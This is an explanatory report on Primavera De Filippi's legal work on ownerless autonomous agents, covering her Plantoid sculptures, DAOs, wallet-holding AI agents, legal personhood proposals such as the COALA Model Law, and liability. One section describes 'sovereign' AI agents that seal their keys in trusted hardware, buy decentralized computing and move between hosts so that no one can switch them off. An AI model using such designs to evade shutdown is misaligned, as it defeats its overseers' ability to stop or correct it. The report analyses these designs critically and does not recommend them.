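# Primavera De Filippi on the Legal Status and Accountability of Autonomous Agents That Nobody Owns

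## What is an autonomous agent that nobody owns?

Primavera De Filippi is a legal scholar and artist who studies software that holds assets and acts with no person in control of it. She is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research centre, and a faculty associate at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. She co-wrote *Blockchain and the Law* (2018) and *Blockchain Governance* (2024). She took up the subject before much of the technology existed. In the announcement for a Harvard talk in April 2014, De Filippi (2014) asked of organizations that nobody owns or controls, "who is actually in charge, responsible for, or accountable for their operations?" She also asked how anyone could make them pay damages if nobody can seize their funds.

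An autonomous agent that nobody owns, in the sense that concerns De Filippi, is a program that controls its own assets and that no person can switch off. Most software does not work this way. A bank's trading program, for example, runs on the bank's computers and moves the bank's money, and the bank can stop it at any time. The technology behind cryptocurrency made this kind of ownerless software possible in practice.

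A blockchain is a shared record that no single operator can alter or switch off. Many computers, called nodes, each hold a copy and follow a common procedure to agree on new entries. Bitcoin uses a blockchain to track who can spend which coins. It has had no major outage for well over a decade, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how crypto and AI combine (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). Other blockchains have gone down repeatedly.

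To spend coins, a person signs a transaction with a private key, a long secret number that matches a public address on the blockchain. The nodes check that the signature fits the address and that the coins have not already been spent. They do not check who is signing, and a program's signature looks the same as a human's, so any person or program with the key can move the coins. A wallet is the software that keeps the key and signs with it.

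A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written once someone triggers it, and that can hold and pay out cryptocurrency. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, is the best-known blockchain for them. No private key opens a smart contract's funds, which move only when a transaction meets the conditions in the code. The contract then has technical ownership of the money, meaning that it controls the money whether or not the law recognizes it as the owner. But if an author writes in a special key that allows later changes, the contract has an operator. A contract on Ethereum also cannot start itself, so somebody has to send it a transaction and pay the fee.

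A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts and has no central manager. Hassan and De Filippi (2021) recount in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* that early promoters imagined companies that would run "without any human involvement", and write that it is unsettled whether "autonomous" still has that meaning. It may require that no human intervene at all, or only that the organization does not depend on the whims of a small group.

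### Two kinds of autonomy

In a 2018 talk for the Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, De Filippi dealt with this ambiguity by distinguishing two senses of the word. A blogger in the audience published live notes on the talk as *An autonomous flower that merges AI and Blockchain* (Joho the Blog, 2018), and warned readers to expect errors, omissions and bad paraphrase. The notes are decent evidence of her ideas but a poor record of her exact wording.

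Decisional autonomy is the capacity of a system to make its own choices. A self-driving car has some, since it picks its route. Operational autonomy is the capacity of a system to keep running without an operator who maintains it or can stop it. The car has no operational autonomy, because its owner can sell it or leave it in the garage. A blockchain has it because no single operator runs the network, and a smart contract on that blockchain therefore has it too. A system can easily have one capacity without the other. For example, a smart contract that pays out a fixed sum on a fixed date makes no choices of its own, but nobody can prevent the payment.

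According to Joho the Blog, De Filippi described most AI systems then in use as closer to slaves than to corporations. She was comparing their position, not claiming that they suffered. People or companies owned, controlled and maintained these systems, which acted as agents for their operators. The systems had no technical means of owning or transferring anything, whereas a corporation has its own property and bank account. On this view, making cleverer choices would not change a system's position, because it would still lack operational autonomy and assets.

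Blockchains seemed to offer both. The famous early example in the talk was a Samsung washing machine that could detect that it was out of soap and order more through a smart contract. De Filippi extended the idea to a car that buys itself from its owner. Somebody would buy a self-driving car and put it to work carrying passengers, and the fares would go into a wallet controlled by the car's own program. Once the balance covered the purchase price, the program would pay off the owner, and from then on the car would belong to nobody. It would keep collecting fares and could spend them on hiring people to work for it.

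A blockchain can keep the car's fares out of a former owner's reach, but it cannot stop someone from towing the car or the manufacturer from disabling its software remotely. It also cannot charge the battery or replace the tyres. The car could pay people for most of these services, and that may be enough for a taxi, much as a company survives by paying its suppliers. But the notes define operational autonomy as running with no maintainer at all, which is a stricter condition.

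### The Plantoid, step by step

De Filippi had by then been building a working example for several years. A Plantoid is a plant-like sculpture whose smart contract collects cryptocurrency and commissions new sculptures. She explains the design in "Plantoid – The Birth of a Blockchain-Based Lifeform", her chapter in *Artists Re:Thinking the Blockchain*, edited by Catlow, Garrett and colleagues (2017). The "body" is recycled steel and electronics, and the "spirit" is a smart contract on Ethereum. She uses biological terms throughout (the call for bids is part of the "mating phase"). In plain terms, the 2017 design has five stages.

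| Stage | What the code does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | Registers the payment and sets off lights, music and movement in the sculpture | Send bitcoins to the sculpture's wallet |
| Threshold | Compares the balance with a target that varies with the sculpture's form and size | Choose the target when they design the sculpture |
| Call for bids | Opens the call once the balance reaches the target | Submit proposals for the next sculpture |
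| Vote | Weights each vote by the voter's donations and works out the winner | Judge the proposals, and vote by sending a tiny payment to the address of the one they prefer |
| Payment | Sends a small share to the parent sculpture and to the makers of the present one, and the rest to the winner | Design, weld, wire and program the new sculpture |

The project page, quoted in a Furtherfield review, suggested that the first Plantoid might need $1,000. De Filippi's example of a royalty is 1 percent of what a sculpture collects, so a Plantoid that raised $1,000 would pass $10 to its parent. Artists earn a lump sum for the commission and later a small share of everything their sculptures and those sculptures' descendants take in. They therefore earn more as other people make more copies, whereas artists under ordinary copyright earn by controlling copies. De Filippi concedes that the arrangement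 resembles multi-level marketing and calls it "a legitimate pyramid scheme".

Each Plantoid also carries rules for its successors, which De Filippi calls its DNA. These rules may set the size or materials of the next sculpture, a percentage for charity, the dividends due to donors, or who decides where the sculpture will stand. The artist is free within those limits. In a Q&A for ArtReview's *Watch* (2025), De Filippi said that all her works rely on people's creative contributions, and that the humans a Plantoid "hires" use their own artistic discretion.

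The code counts money, opens and closes a vote, and pays the artist. It cannot tell a good sculpture from a bad one, as De Filippi told Verbist (2017) in *Primavera De Filippi*, so the donors have to judge. It also cannot build the sculpture. The blockchain guarantees that the payment will go through, but not that the artist will then deliver anything.

The 2017 design also has a less visible gap. Donors paid in bitcoin, while the rules lived on Ethereum, a separate blockchain. Spending bitcoins requires a signature from a private key, and an ordinary smart contract can't keep a key secret because, as Allen and colleagues point out, blockchains do not by themselves keep data confidential. Presumably some computer outside Ethereum held the key, and whoever ran it could, in principle, have taken the money. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's statement that Plantoids own themselves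 and answer to no one, "not even" their creator.

The project continues in a changed form, which De Filippi described in a 2026 interview with Meier, *When the Artwork Hires the Artist*. People who donate cryptocurrency now receive a "seed" in return. The seed is an NFT (non-fungible token), a unique digital item whose ownership the blockchain records. Donors can sell their seeds, and royalties from later sales go to the Plantoid. Once the Plantoid has enough money, its smart contract opens a call for proposals, seed holders vote, and the contract pays the winner. Someone who buys a seed can therefore help choose the sculpture's offspring without ever having donated. *Plantoid14*, from the gallery Gazelli Art House, dates one recent sculpture to 2023. That sculpture produces animated poetry when someone donates to it. The gallery showed work from the project in London in 2025.

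De Filippi told Meier that what she puts on the blockchain stays there, at least in theory, but the services that connect it to the sculptures keep going out of date or out of business. She constantly repairs them, along with the AI that generates the art. "Autonomy is an aspiration," she said. In 2017 she had told Verbist that her dream project was an artwork able to reproduce "untethered from me or any other artist". Nine years later she was still maintaining the work, and often still building the next one herself.

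When an audience member asked in 2018 whether anybody owns a Plantoid, De Filippi answered, according to Joho the Blog, that she owned the physical object but neither the code nor the smart contract. She added that if the sculpture broke, she could build another and connect it to the same contract. Her answer is more careful than the chapter, where she had written that nobody can buy or own a Plantoid. The art market has treated the bodies as ordinary goods. Kate Vass Galerie's *Primavera De Filippi*, for example, lists Plantoid #5 as sold out. If the claim that nobody owns a Plantoid holds at all, it applies only to a balance of cryptocurrency and the rules for spending it.

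On De Filippi's scale, a Plantoid scores low on decisional autonomy. The recent ones make choices of a sort when they generate poems, but none that affect where the money goes. Only part of a Plantoid is operationally autonomous. The contract would keep running without De Filippi, but the sculpture and the software around it would eventually stop working.

### A DAO with voting members

In an ordinary DAO, the members make the decisions, so its decisional autonomy comes entirely from them and not from the software. They propose a payment and vote on it, and if enough votes are in favour, the smart contract releases the funds. Hassan and De Filippi record that TheDAO, an investment fund launched on Ethereum in 2016, drew some 11,000 investors and $150 million on this basis.

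A DAO's operational autonomy is real but limited. No manager can refuse to carry out a vote, and no bank can freeze its account. But under the early definition by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, which Hassan and De Filippi quote, a large enough majority of members can spend the DAO's funds and modify its code, so they can also stop it. No single person operates such a DAO, but its members do so collectively.

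Sometimes a single person does control a DAO. Many DAOs give out votes in proportion to tokens, and tokens are for sale. De Filippi told Meier that a rich buyer can gain significant power this way, and can split it among several pseudonyms so that nobody notices someone is in charge. "Governance isn't eliminated," she said. For a lawyer looking for a responsible person, this means somebody may well control a DAO that looks ownerless, but that control may be very hard to prove.

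### AI agents with wallets

The third system is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions and, in this case, has cryptocurrency to spend. In the abstract of their conference talk *When operational autonomy of blockchains meets decisional autonomy of AI*, De Filippi and Fannizadeh (2025) write that smart contracts supply operational autonomy and AI supplies decisional autonomy, and that "distinct and novel legal challenges emerge" when the two meet. Their examples, which they present as partly speculative, are blockchain systems that rely on AI models for decisions and DAOs directed by an AI. This report extends De Filippi's argument by applying the distinction to the wallet-holding agents now in use and by asking where the model runs, and neither step should be read as her stated view.

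Giving an agent a wallet is now easy. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm (2025)* describes off-the-shelf tools such as Coinbase's AgentKit and ElizaOS. AgentKit lets an agent manage a wallet and put smart contracts on a blockchain, and ElizaOS is a framework with a ready-made agent for launching joke currencies. De Filippi's old complaint that AI systems have no technical means of transferring assets no longer applies to these agents.

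It is less clear whether these agents have gained operational autonomy. In a typical set-up, a program on a rented server sends a description of the situation to a language model, which usually runs on another company's machines. The program turns the model's decision into a transaction, signs it with the private key and sends it to the blockchain. Only this last step happens on infrastructure that nobody can switch off. Language models are far too large to run on a public blockchain, where many nodes repeat the same computation. The server's host, the model's provider and anyone who holds a copy of the key can each stop the agent.

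Allen and colleagues list the opposite belief as an industry misconception. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy" from "execution autonomy", nearly as De Filippi does, and argue that a wallet adds to neither, because it doesn't make an agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. It provides automation, since the agent can pay without a human approving each transaction, but conventional payment systems can offer that too. This seems right for the typical set-up, where the agent is the opposite of the Plantoid in that it has plenty of decisional autonomy but somebody can shut it down.

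Some developers have tried to build agents that can't be switched off. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call an agent "sovereign" when its autonomy comes from the infrastructure it runs on. Such an agent generates its private key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. It buys computing power from decentralized networks with what it earns from trading or selling services. When the money runs out, it freezes, and anyone who tops up the wallet can revive it. Much of the paper is design fiction, built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, but it also describes a real project, Spore.fun, which began in 2024 and runs AI agents that hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents.

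Hu and Fangting also add a route to ownerlessness that the Plantoid and taxi examples don't cover. Most agents of this kind start with an owner, who holds the controlling keys and takes the profit. Then the owner dies or loses the keys, or the members of the DAO in charge gradually lose interest. The agent keeps running, even though nobody freed it or designed it to be free.

Hu and Fangting write that none of the companies involved can see inside the sealed environment or stop the agent. They are right that the companies can't see inside, provided the chip works as advertised. But sealing only protects the key from theft and the program from tampering, and whoever owns the machine can still unplug it. A sovereign agent survives that only if its program and key can move to another host and some provider keeps selling it the use of a model. If the only copy of the key were lost with the machine,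 the agent's money would stay on the blockchain for good, and no person or program could spend it. With enough willing hosts in enough countries, shutting down such an agent could become very difficult, and Allen and colleagues themselves list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency.

Agents that come close to this still look rare. More than 17,000 agents had launched on one platform, Virtuals, by September 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains (2026)*, a study of cryptocurrency investment agents. The platform's team said in interviews that successful agents had needed people with trading expertise behind them. Most agents on the platform had only basic connections to outside services, and few could carry out advanced transactions by themselves.

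## Should such an agent be a legal person?

A legal person can hold rights and duties in law. Humans and companies are legal persons, so a company can own a building or sue a supplier in its own name. A Plantoid is not a legal person. According to Joho the Blog, De Filippi gave four reasons in the 2018 talk why people might want to extend this status to autonomous devices. The devices could then own assets, make contracts, sue and be sued, and limit their liability. She added that a blockchain makes this possible without anyone declaring the robot a legal person.

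De Filippi can hardly have meant her claim to cover all four functions, although it literally does, because she went on to say that a Plantoid cannot sue for breach of contract unless the legal system recognizes it as a person. The more modest claim that a blockchain can supply some of the functions is worth testing one function at a time.

### What code can and cannot supply

Code handles assets best, since holding and paying out money is much of what an owner does. But legal owners also have a claim against people who take or damage their property. If a hacker found a bug and emptied a Plantoid's contract, the Plantoid would have no such claim. The contract also can't hold anything that doesn't exist on a blockchain, such as the sculpture's steel body.

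A Plantoid's code shields its assets from more creditors than company law does. *Model Law for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Choi, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021), a draft statute, calls "entity shielding" the core goal of legal personality. A company's assets form a separate pool that the company's own creditors can reach but its owners' personal creditors cannot. A Plantoid's contract blocks both groups, so a donor's bank cannot take the donations to cover the donor's debts, and neither can an artist take them to recover money the Plantoid owes. Company law usually puts the company's creditors ahead of its owners, but the blockchain protects the entity without giving the people who deal with it that protection.

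In a contract with an artist, code guarantees only the payment. If the artist takes the money and builds nothing, somebody has to go to court. De Filippi asked in the talk whether the parties were the original author and the new artist, and who could sue whom, and said there was no answer yet.

Code cannot give an agent the ability to sue or be sued, because courts decide who may appear before them. It also cannot provide limited liability, because no program can bind a court. Under limited liability, courts may not make a company's members personally pay its debts. An agent with no members would have little use for this rule, except to protect the people who built or funded it.

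### The comparison with companies

De Filippi doubted the usual analogy between robots and corporations because a corporation has people associated with it and a device does not. The law acts on companies largely through those people. A fine costs the shareholders money, a court can give orders to the directors, and someone receives the legal notices. A fine on a Plantoid might delay its next sculpture, but nobody would have a reason to run it differently, and perhaps nobody could.

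Her talk also mentioned New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) explains that the river's status rests on the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor, and on their duty to act as its guardians. So the river, though neither a human nor a company, also has people responsible for it, which makes it a weaker precedent than it may first appear.

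Politicians have taken opposing positions on legal personhood for AI. Pearson recounts in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that the European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017. More recently, legislators in a few US states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood, while President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them.

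### Alegality and the two kinds of ownership

In 2022 De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers examined why blockchain systems are so hard to classify legally. Their answer relies on alegality, the quality of acts that existing law can classify neither as legal nor as illegal, and that challenge its boundaries. They drew on the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who holds that every legal order settles who ought to do what, where and when. It therefore has four kinds of boundary, and an alegal act calls at least one of them into question. Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood had used the word differently in 2014, to suggest that blockchains, like forces of nature, simply lie outside the law.

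| Boundary | An act that challenges it | A blockchain example |
|---|---|---|
| Time (when) | Revolutionaries declare a new state | Bitcoin's founding paper sets out a form of money that no law had provided for |
| Place (where) | Migrants cross a border to work | TheDAO runs on computers around the world and has no registration in any country |
| Content (what) | Citizens hold a people's tribunal without state authority | Control of a private key works as ownership, whatever the law's view of who owns the coins |
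| Subject (who) | Enslaved people join the campaign for abolition | A program holds assets although it is not a person |

An alegal act is different from an exempt one because the law itself grants exemptions, such as a diplomat's immunity from prosecution. Lawmakers can absorb many alegal acts without much trouble, as they did when they extended copyright law to online piracy. The authors were most interested in what Lindahl calls fault lines, where lawmakers could absorb the act only by disturbing principles that the rest of the law depends on.

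Technical ownership of cryptocurrency can differ from legal ownership. A thief who steals a private key gains technical ownership of the coins, but they still legally belong to the victim, and the difficulty lies in getting them back. A Plantoid's balance, however, may have no legal owner at all. De Filippi says the smart contract is not hers, the donors have given their money away, and nobody has yet chosen the next artist. The only remaining candidate is the contract itself, which cannot legally own anything.

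The three authors argue that to close this gap, a legal order would have to accept that an artificial entity can own digital assets with no human involved. They see a similar problem in the status of DAOs. A company must be registered or recognized under the law of at least one country, but an unregistered DAO has no strong tie to any country. If such a DAO counted as a legal person, legal persons would no longer have to come from national law. The authors think this would require a radical change across many legal systems.

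They probably overstate the strain. A legislature could grant personhood to any program that met certain conditions, and national law would create that person just as it creates companies. Lindahl's theory is also a debatable fit. He reserves alegality for people engaged in political action, and the three authors stretch it to cover technology that makes such action possible, which they call "alegality by design". But it is De Filippi, rather than the Plantoid, who makes demands on the legal order by building it, and courts already know how to deal with people who build things.

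### The COALA Model Law

De Filippi had already helped to draft a statute of this kind. The Coalition of Automated Legal Applications (COALA), a group she helped to found, published its Model Law in 2021 as a template for national legislatures, and she and Mannan were among its eleven contributors. Choi and colleagues describe unregistered DAOs as alegal, and present the Model Law as a way for governments to redraw their legal boundaries to include them. Under the Model Law, a DAO that qualifies can sue and be sued, own land and other property, and do whatever else a company lawfully may, and its members have limited liability.

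The Model Law relies on two kinds of equivalence. Functional equivalence treats a new object as if it were one that the law already covers. For example, an electronic document can count as a paper one, and shares recorded on a blockchain can count as valid shares. For regulatory equivalence, the drafters identify the purpose of a rule, consider which procedures could serve it, and ask whether a technology can do the same. States make companies register so that the public can find reliable information about them. Anyone can verify that a DAO on a public blockchain exists and see what it does, so the drafters conclude that putting it there serves this purpose as well as registration does.

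Under the Model Law, a DAO meets eleven conditions instead of registering. It must run on a blockchain that anyone can use and help to operate, and have a public address where anyone can follow its transactions. Its code must be open source and have passed a security review. It needs an interface and by-laws that a layperson can understand, a way for outsiders to contact it, technically decentralized governance, and at least one member at all times. It must also offer two ways of resolving disputes, one for members and participants and one for third parties. Once a DAO meets the conditions and announces that it does, it is a legal person in every state that has adopted the Model Law, without needing an official's approval.

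The arrangements for third parties look like the weakest substitute. The drafters concede that no blockchain-based process met minimum standards of due process, and they rely on warning people in advance ("participant beware"). An artist can read the warning and turn down the commission, but a passer-by injured by the sculpture has not agreed to anything. According to the commentary, a legal representative will handle disputes that arbitration cannot settle, but the article itself says only that a DAO "may choose" to have one.

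Nord (2023), in *Comparison of Utah, New Hampshire, and Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organizations Legislation*, reports that Utah enacted a modified version of the Model Law in March 2023 and that the Model Law influenced a New Hampshire bill. New Hampshire's governor signed that bill in 2024. Both states restored a registration requirement.

Wyoming had taken another route in 2021, when it let DAOs register as a type of limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose members can largely decide by agreement how it is managed. Choi and colleagues object that such laws make poor use of the technology's cross-border character. Wyoming's law would also suit a Plantoid badly. UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026), a review for the United Nations trade law commission, explains that an algorithm may manage a Wyoming DAO only if the DAO's smart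 contracts can be updated, which would rule out a contract that nobody can change.

UNCITRAL concludes that no jurisdiction has yet made DAOs a wholly new kind of legal person, but Nord calls the Utah and New Hampshire forms distinct corporate entities. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Utah has a separate form for DAOs but applies its LLC statute to matters that neither the DAO act nor the by-laws cover. UNCITRAL also writes that the Model Law "intentionally avoids defining DAOs as legal persons". This is hard to reconcile with Article 2, titled "Legal personality", which makes a DAO a separate legal entity.

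### Does the Model Law cover an agent without members?

The Model Law does not cover an entity with no members, because Article 4 requires at least one at any given time. But that member does not have to be human. The Model Law defines a member as "any person or DAO" with governance rights, and a person as an individual, a company or another body of persons. One DAO could therefore be the sole member of another. The member DAO does not have to meet the eleven conditions itself, so on a literal reading it could have no members of its own. This looks like an unintended loophole, since the definition of a DAO also calls for rules that let "a multiplicity of actors" coordinate.

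AI agents with wallets fall outside the Model Law for a different reason. The law excludes any smart contract that a single private key controls, because one party could then change how the contract operates. An agent that holds a key but has no smart contract is not a DAO. It could buy governance tokens in a DAO, but it is neither a person nor a DAO, so under the law's definitions it could not be the one member that the DAO needs.

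A Plantoid would have a better chance. The people who hold its seeds vote on the next commission, which probably counts as a governance right and makes them members. A new Plantoid would have no members, and so would not qualify, until someone donated to it. It could then become a legal person if it met the other ten conditions, which would allow it to sue an artist who failed to deliver. But it would qualify because humans vote in it, not because it is an agent that nobody owns.

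State laws such as Utah Code's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act* and the New Hampshire General Court's *New Hampshire Decentralized Autonomous Organization act* (2024) require more human involvement.

| Law | Members | Other people or firms it requires |
|---|---|---|
| COALA Model Law | At least one, who may be a person, a company or another DAO | None, though the DAO may appoint a legal representative |
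| Utah | At least one person | An individual among the organizers, an individual as legal representative, and a registered agent in the state |
| New Hampshire | No stated minimum | A registered agent with an office in the state |

New Hampshire comes closest to accepting a legal entity with no people in it. Unless the by-laws provide otherwise, a DAO there survives the death of any participant. But it must have a system through which people can govern it, and it must keep a registered agent, a local person or firm that receives legal papers. The agent can resign with 31 days' notice, and somebody then has to find another. A Plantoid registered there would become a legal person, but it would then depend on a maintainer, which operational autonomy is supposed to avoid.

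### Rival proposals

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks that software can already have most of this without a new statute. Bayern (2016) observes in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the state of an algorithm. So the founder of an LLC can write an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program determines, and then withdraw. Bayern (2021) describes the result in *In the Company of Robots* as an LLC with "zero members" that is controlled only by software, which does not have to be intelligent.

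*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) replies to critics who expect courts to find some way to block this. Some think the idea strays too far from legal experience, and others think judges will worry about robots taking over the world. In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, if at all. This is a good answer to De Filippi's doubt about devices, because it shows that a company can have many members on paper and nobody in charge. But it could equally persuade a legislator to forbid both arrangements.

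Bayern replies that courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the place where it was formed, so one permissive jurisdiction may be enough. A legislature can still rule out memberless companies under its own law. Wyoming has a nonprofit form for DAOs that requires at least 100 members and, according to UNCITRAL, dissolves automatically if it has fewer. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he grants that everything in law is subject to dispute but argues that regulators would find it very hard to prevent memberless companies.

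If Bayern is right, his technique would make the biggest and earliest difference to a Plantoid. De Filippi could form an LLC, bind it to follow the Plantoid's smart contract, give it the sculpture and withdraw. The company could own the steel body, sign the commission and sue the artist. But the Plantoid's code cannot detect that the artist has failed or instruct a lawyer. The donors would have to decide whether the artist had failed and whether to sue, through a vote that somebody had already written into the code.

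Newer American proposals still require an owner. In July 2026, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez proposed a legal entity for AI agents in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. The Innovation Attorney explains in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that an AI agent would make the entity's decisions and that the entity would have a single human or corporate member. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) proposes an "A-corp" that AIs run and humans own, with a public record of changes in ownership. Either form would suit a company that wants its agent to sign contracts, but a Plantoid would need an owner before De Filippi could use either one for it.

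Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and hand out as needed. An AI therefore doesn't have to be either a full person or a mere thing, and society doesn't have to settle whether it is conscious. Their central example, which is close to De Filippi's, is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. Under a similar rule, a court could hold the AI itself liable, seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software.

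Applied to a Plantoid, this approach would let an injured person name the Plantoid as the defendant, without giving it any right to sue or to vote. The Plantoid already has what the authors call an address, a stable point where others can identify it and hold it to its duties. They accept that a cryptographic address could serve as one. The comparison with ships fails when it comes to collecting money. A court can seize a valuable ship in harbour, but a bailiff cannot open the contract that holds a Plantoid's funds. A court could take the sculpture, but De Filippi could replace it.

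*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration for AI agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a "legal-governance object", a new category with legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage people to register. Full registration also requires a surety bond and a Ricardian contract. The bond is money set aside in advance to pay claims, posted through a smart contract. The Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and software can read, governs disputes. Werbach expects the resulting records to make an insurance market for AI agents possible.

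A Plantoid is not much of an AI agent, but if the scheme admitted it, the bond would be the useful part. The code could lock up a share of the donations for valid claims, so claimants would not need to seize the rest. The designer would have to build this in from the start, because it could not be added later to a contract that allows no changes. Limited liability might persuade De Filippi to register a new Plantoid, but it offers no benefit to an agent whose maker has died or lost interest.

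In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel raises this objection to a different registration proposal, asking how anyone can require anything of an entity with no one behind it. That proposal puts the duty on the businesses the agent deals with, such as computing providers and payment companies, by making them liable for serving an unregistered agent. A Plantoid's smart contract has no account with either. It deals mainly with artists, who under that proposal would have to turn down commissions from an unregistered sculpture.

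## Who is liable when it causes harm?

A Plantoid that injures someone cannot be a defendant unless a legal system recognizes it, so the victim has to look for a person or company behind it. In 2014, De Filippi asked who is responsible and how the victim gets paid, questions she also raised in an essay for WIRED. These are separate problems because the victim may find that the liable person has no money, or that a smart contract holds plenty of money but nobody behind it is liable.

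### Creators, users and the DAO itself

In *Ethereum*, her slides for the Harvard talk, De Filippi (2014) listed three parties that might be liable and briefly noted a doubt about each. Creators may be anonymous and have no control, users may have acted in good faith, and law enforcement may not be able to reach the DAO itself. She called the result "legal limbo".

De Filippi wrote in the announcement of the talk that such organizations, once they are on the blockchain, "no longer need (nor heed) their creators". But product liability law largely concerns the period before release, when the creator has complete control. A carmaker is liable for brakes that were defective when the car left the factory, even though it no longer controls the car. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, and victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. It exempts free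 and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would protect some hobbyists who release an agent for free.

Developers who keep working on a system may have further duties. In *Tulip Trading*, a company that said it had lost the keys to its bitcoins sued Bitcoin's developers, arguing that they had to help it recover the coins. England's Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that the developers might owe such a duty and that the question should go to trial, but the case was never tried.

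Good faith is a strong defence for a customer, because someone who pays a DAO to store files has no reason to know that it also defrauds people. Good faith is a much weaker defence for someone who helps to run the DAO, since business partners can owe their firm's debts even if they acted honestly.

De Filippi and her co-author Aaron Wright returned to enforcement in *Blockchain and the Law* (2018). The book builds on their 2015 idea of "lex cryptographia", rules that smart contracts and DAOs administer by themselves. According to a review of the same title by Quintais, Bodó and colleagues (2019), the book traces most of the technology's potential for unlawful use to features that hinder enforcement, including pseudonymous users and code that runs independently of any one party. The reviewers complain that it is often unclear which country's law the book is discussing. This matters for liability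 because the law on whether a DAO's members must pay its debts, for example, varies from place to place.

### Autonomous devices and compulsory insurance

In the 2018 talk, De Filippi began with devices that still have makers and owners. According to Joho the Blog, she considered whether the manufacturer, the software developer, the user or a third party might be liable. A person who drives a car into a wall is usually at fault, but when the car drives itself, some of the responsibility shifts from the user to the developer. The software may have a bug or a security hole, it may draw wrong conclusions from its data, or the developer may have built in a bad moral choice.

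De Filippi pointed out that even programs without bugs can follow incompatible rules and behave unpredictably when they interact. It may then be hard to establish what caused an accident. She expected manufacturers and owners to have only limited liability and suggested that the law might require insurance for potentially harmful devices.

Insurance suits accidents like these because legislators can require the insurer to pay without anyone deciding who was at fault, but it is harder to apply to ownerless devices. Compulsory car insurance works because the state registers cars and can fine an owner who lets a policy lapse. A Plantoid's code could pay premiums from donations, much as it could lock up money for Werbach's bond, but somebody would have to sign the policy, and nobody would face a penalty if the payments stopped.

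In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hit by drivers who are uninsured or have disappeared, using money from a levy on insurers. A similar fund could compensate victims of ownerless agents, though legislators would have to decide which businesses should contribute.

### Two harms by a Plantoid

In the same talk, De Filippi discussed two harms that her own Plantoid might cause. Joho the Blog reports that she thought she would probably be liable if the sculpture fell on someone. As for the possibility that its smart contract was funding terrorism, she said that she did not own the contract and that the physical object was only reacting to donations. The blogger objected that the sculpture reacted in order to attract more money, and she replied that it would be up to the judge.

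De Filippi's answer about the falling sculpture is plausible, but ownership is only one reason for it. She might also have designed the base, chosen the spot and set the sculpture up. In many legal systems, a person who does these things carelessly is liable for a resulting injury, no matter who owns the object. A gallery that hung the sculpture badly could therefore be liable without owning it, and De Filippi could still be liable for her own bad weld after selling the sculpture to a collector.

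The terrorism case is harder, but not because the contract has no owner. Under the UN's 1999 convention on terrorist financing, a person who deliberately provides or collects funds, intending or knowing that they will be used for terrorism, commits an offence whether or not that person owns the money.

Suppose a Plantoid's rules send 5 percent of all donations to a charity that secretly finances attacks. If De Filippi knew this when she wrote the rules, she could be guilty even though she had given up every right to the money. If she didn't know, her ignorance would give her a good defence. If she found out a year later, she might be unable to change the contract, but she could still unplug the sculpture. If she kept repairing it while it lit up and moved for donors, a prosecutor could argue that she was knowingly helping to collect the money.

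Donors could be liable too. If they knowingly voted to give a commission to a terrorist group, they would be more directly involved in the offence than De Filippi, who only built the voting system. The makers of a Plantoid receive a small share of what it collects as royalties. Profit alone seldom makes someone liable, but it would weaken her argument that the contract has nothing to do with her.

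Not owning the contract is therefore a defence only against claims that depend on ownership. De Filippi may have meant only this, since she left the outcome to the judge.

### How American courts have treated DAOs

Claiming that a DAO has no owner is also unlikely to protect the people who run it from liability. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) explains that a general partnership or an unincorporated association can exist without registration, so DAO members may belong to one unintentionally. They then risk joint and several liability, under which a creditor can demand the whole debt from any one of them. *The Distributed Liability of Distributed Ledgers* warned in 2018 that courts might treat blockchain projects as joint ventures and spread liability across all their owners and operators.

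Two of the best-known American cases concern the same DAO, first called bZx DAO and later Ooki DAO. A company called bZeroX ran software on Ethereum for trading with borrowed money, and in 2021 it handed control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, then sued Ooki DAO for alleged violations of the Commodity Exchange Act, according to *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024).

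The CFTC delivered its legal papers through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum. A federal court in California accepted this and allowed the CFTC to sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge ruled against it by default, imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

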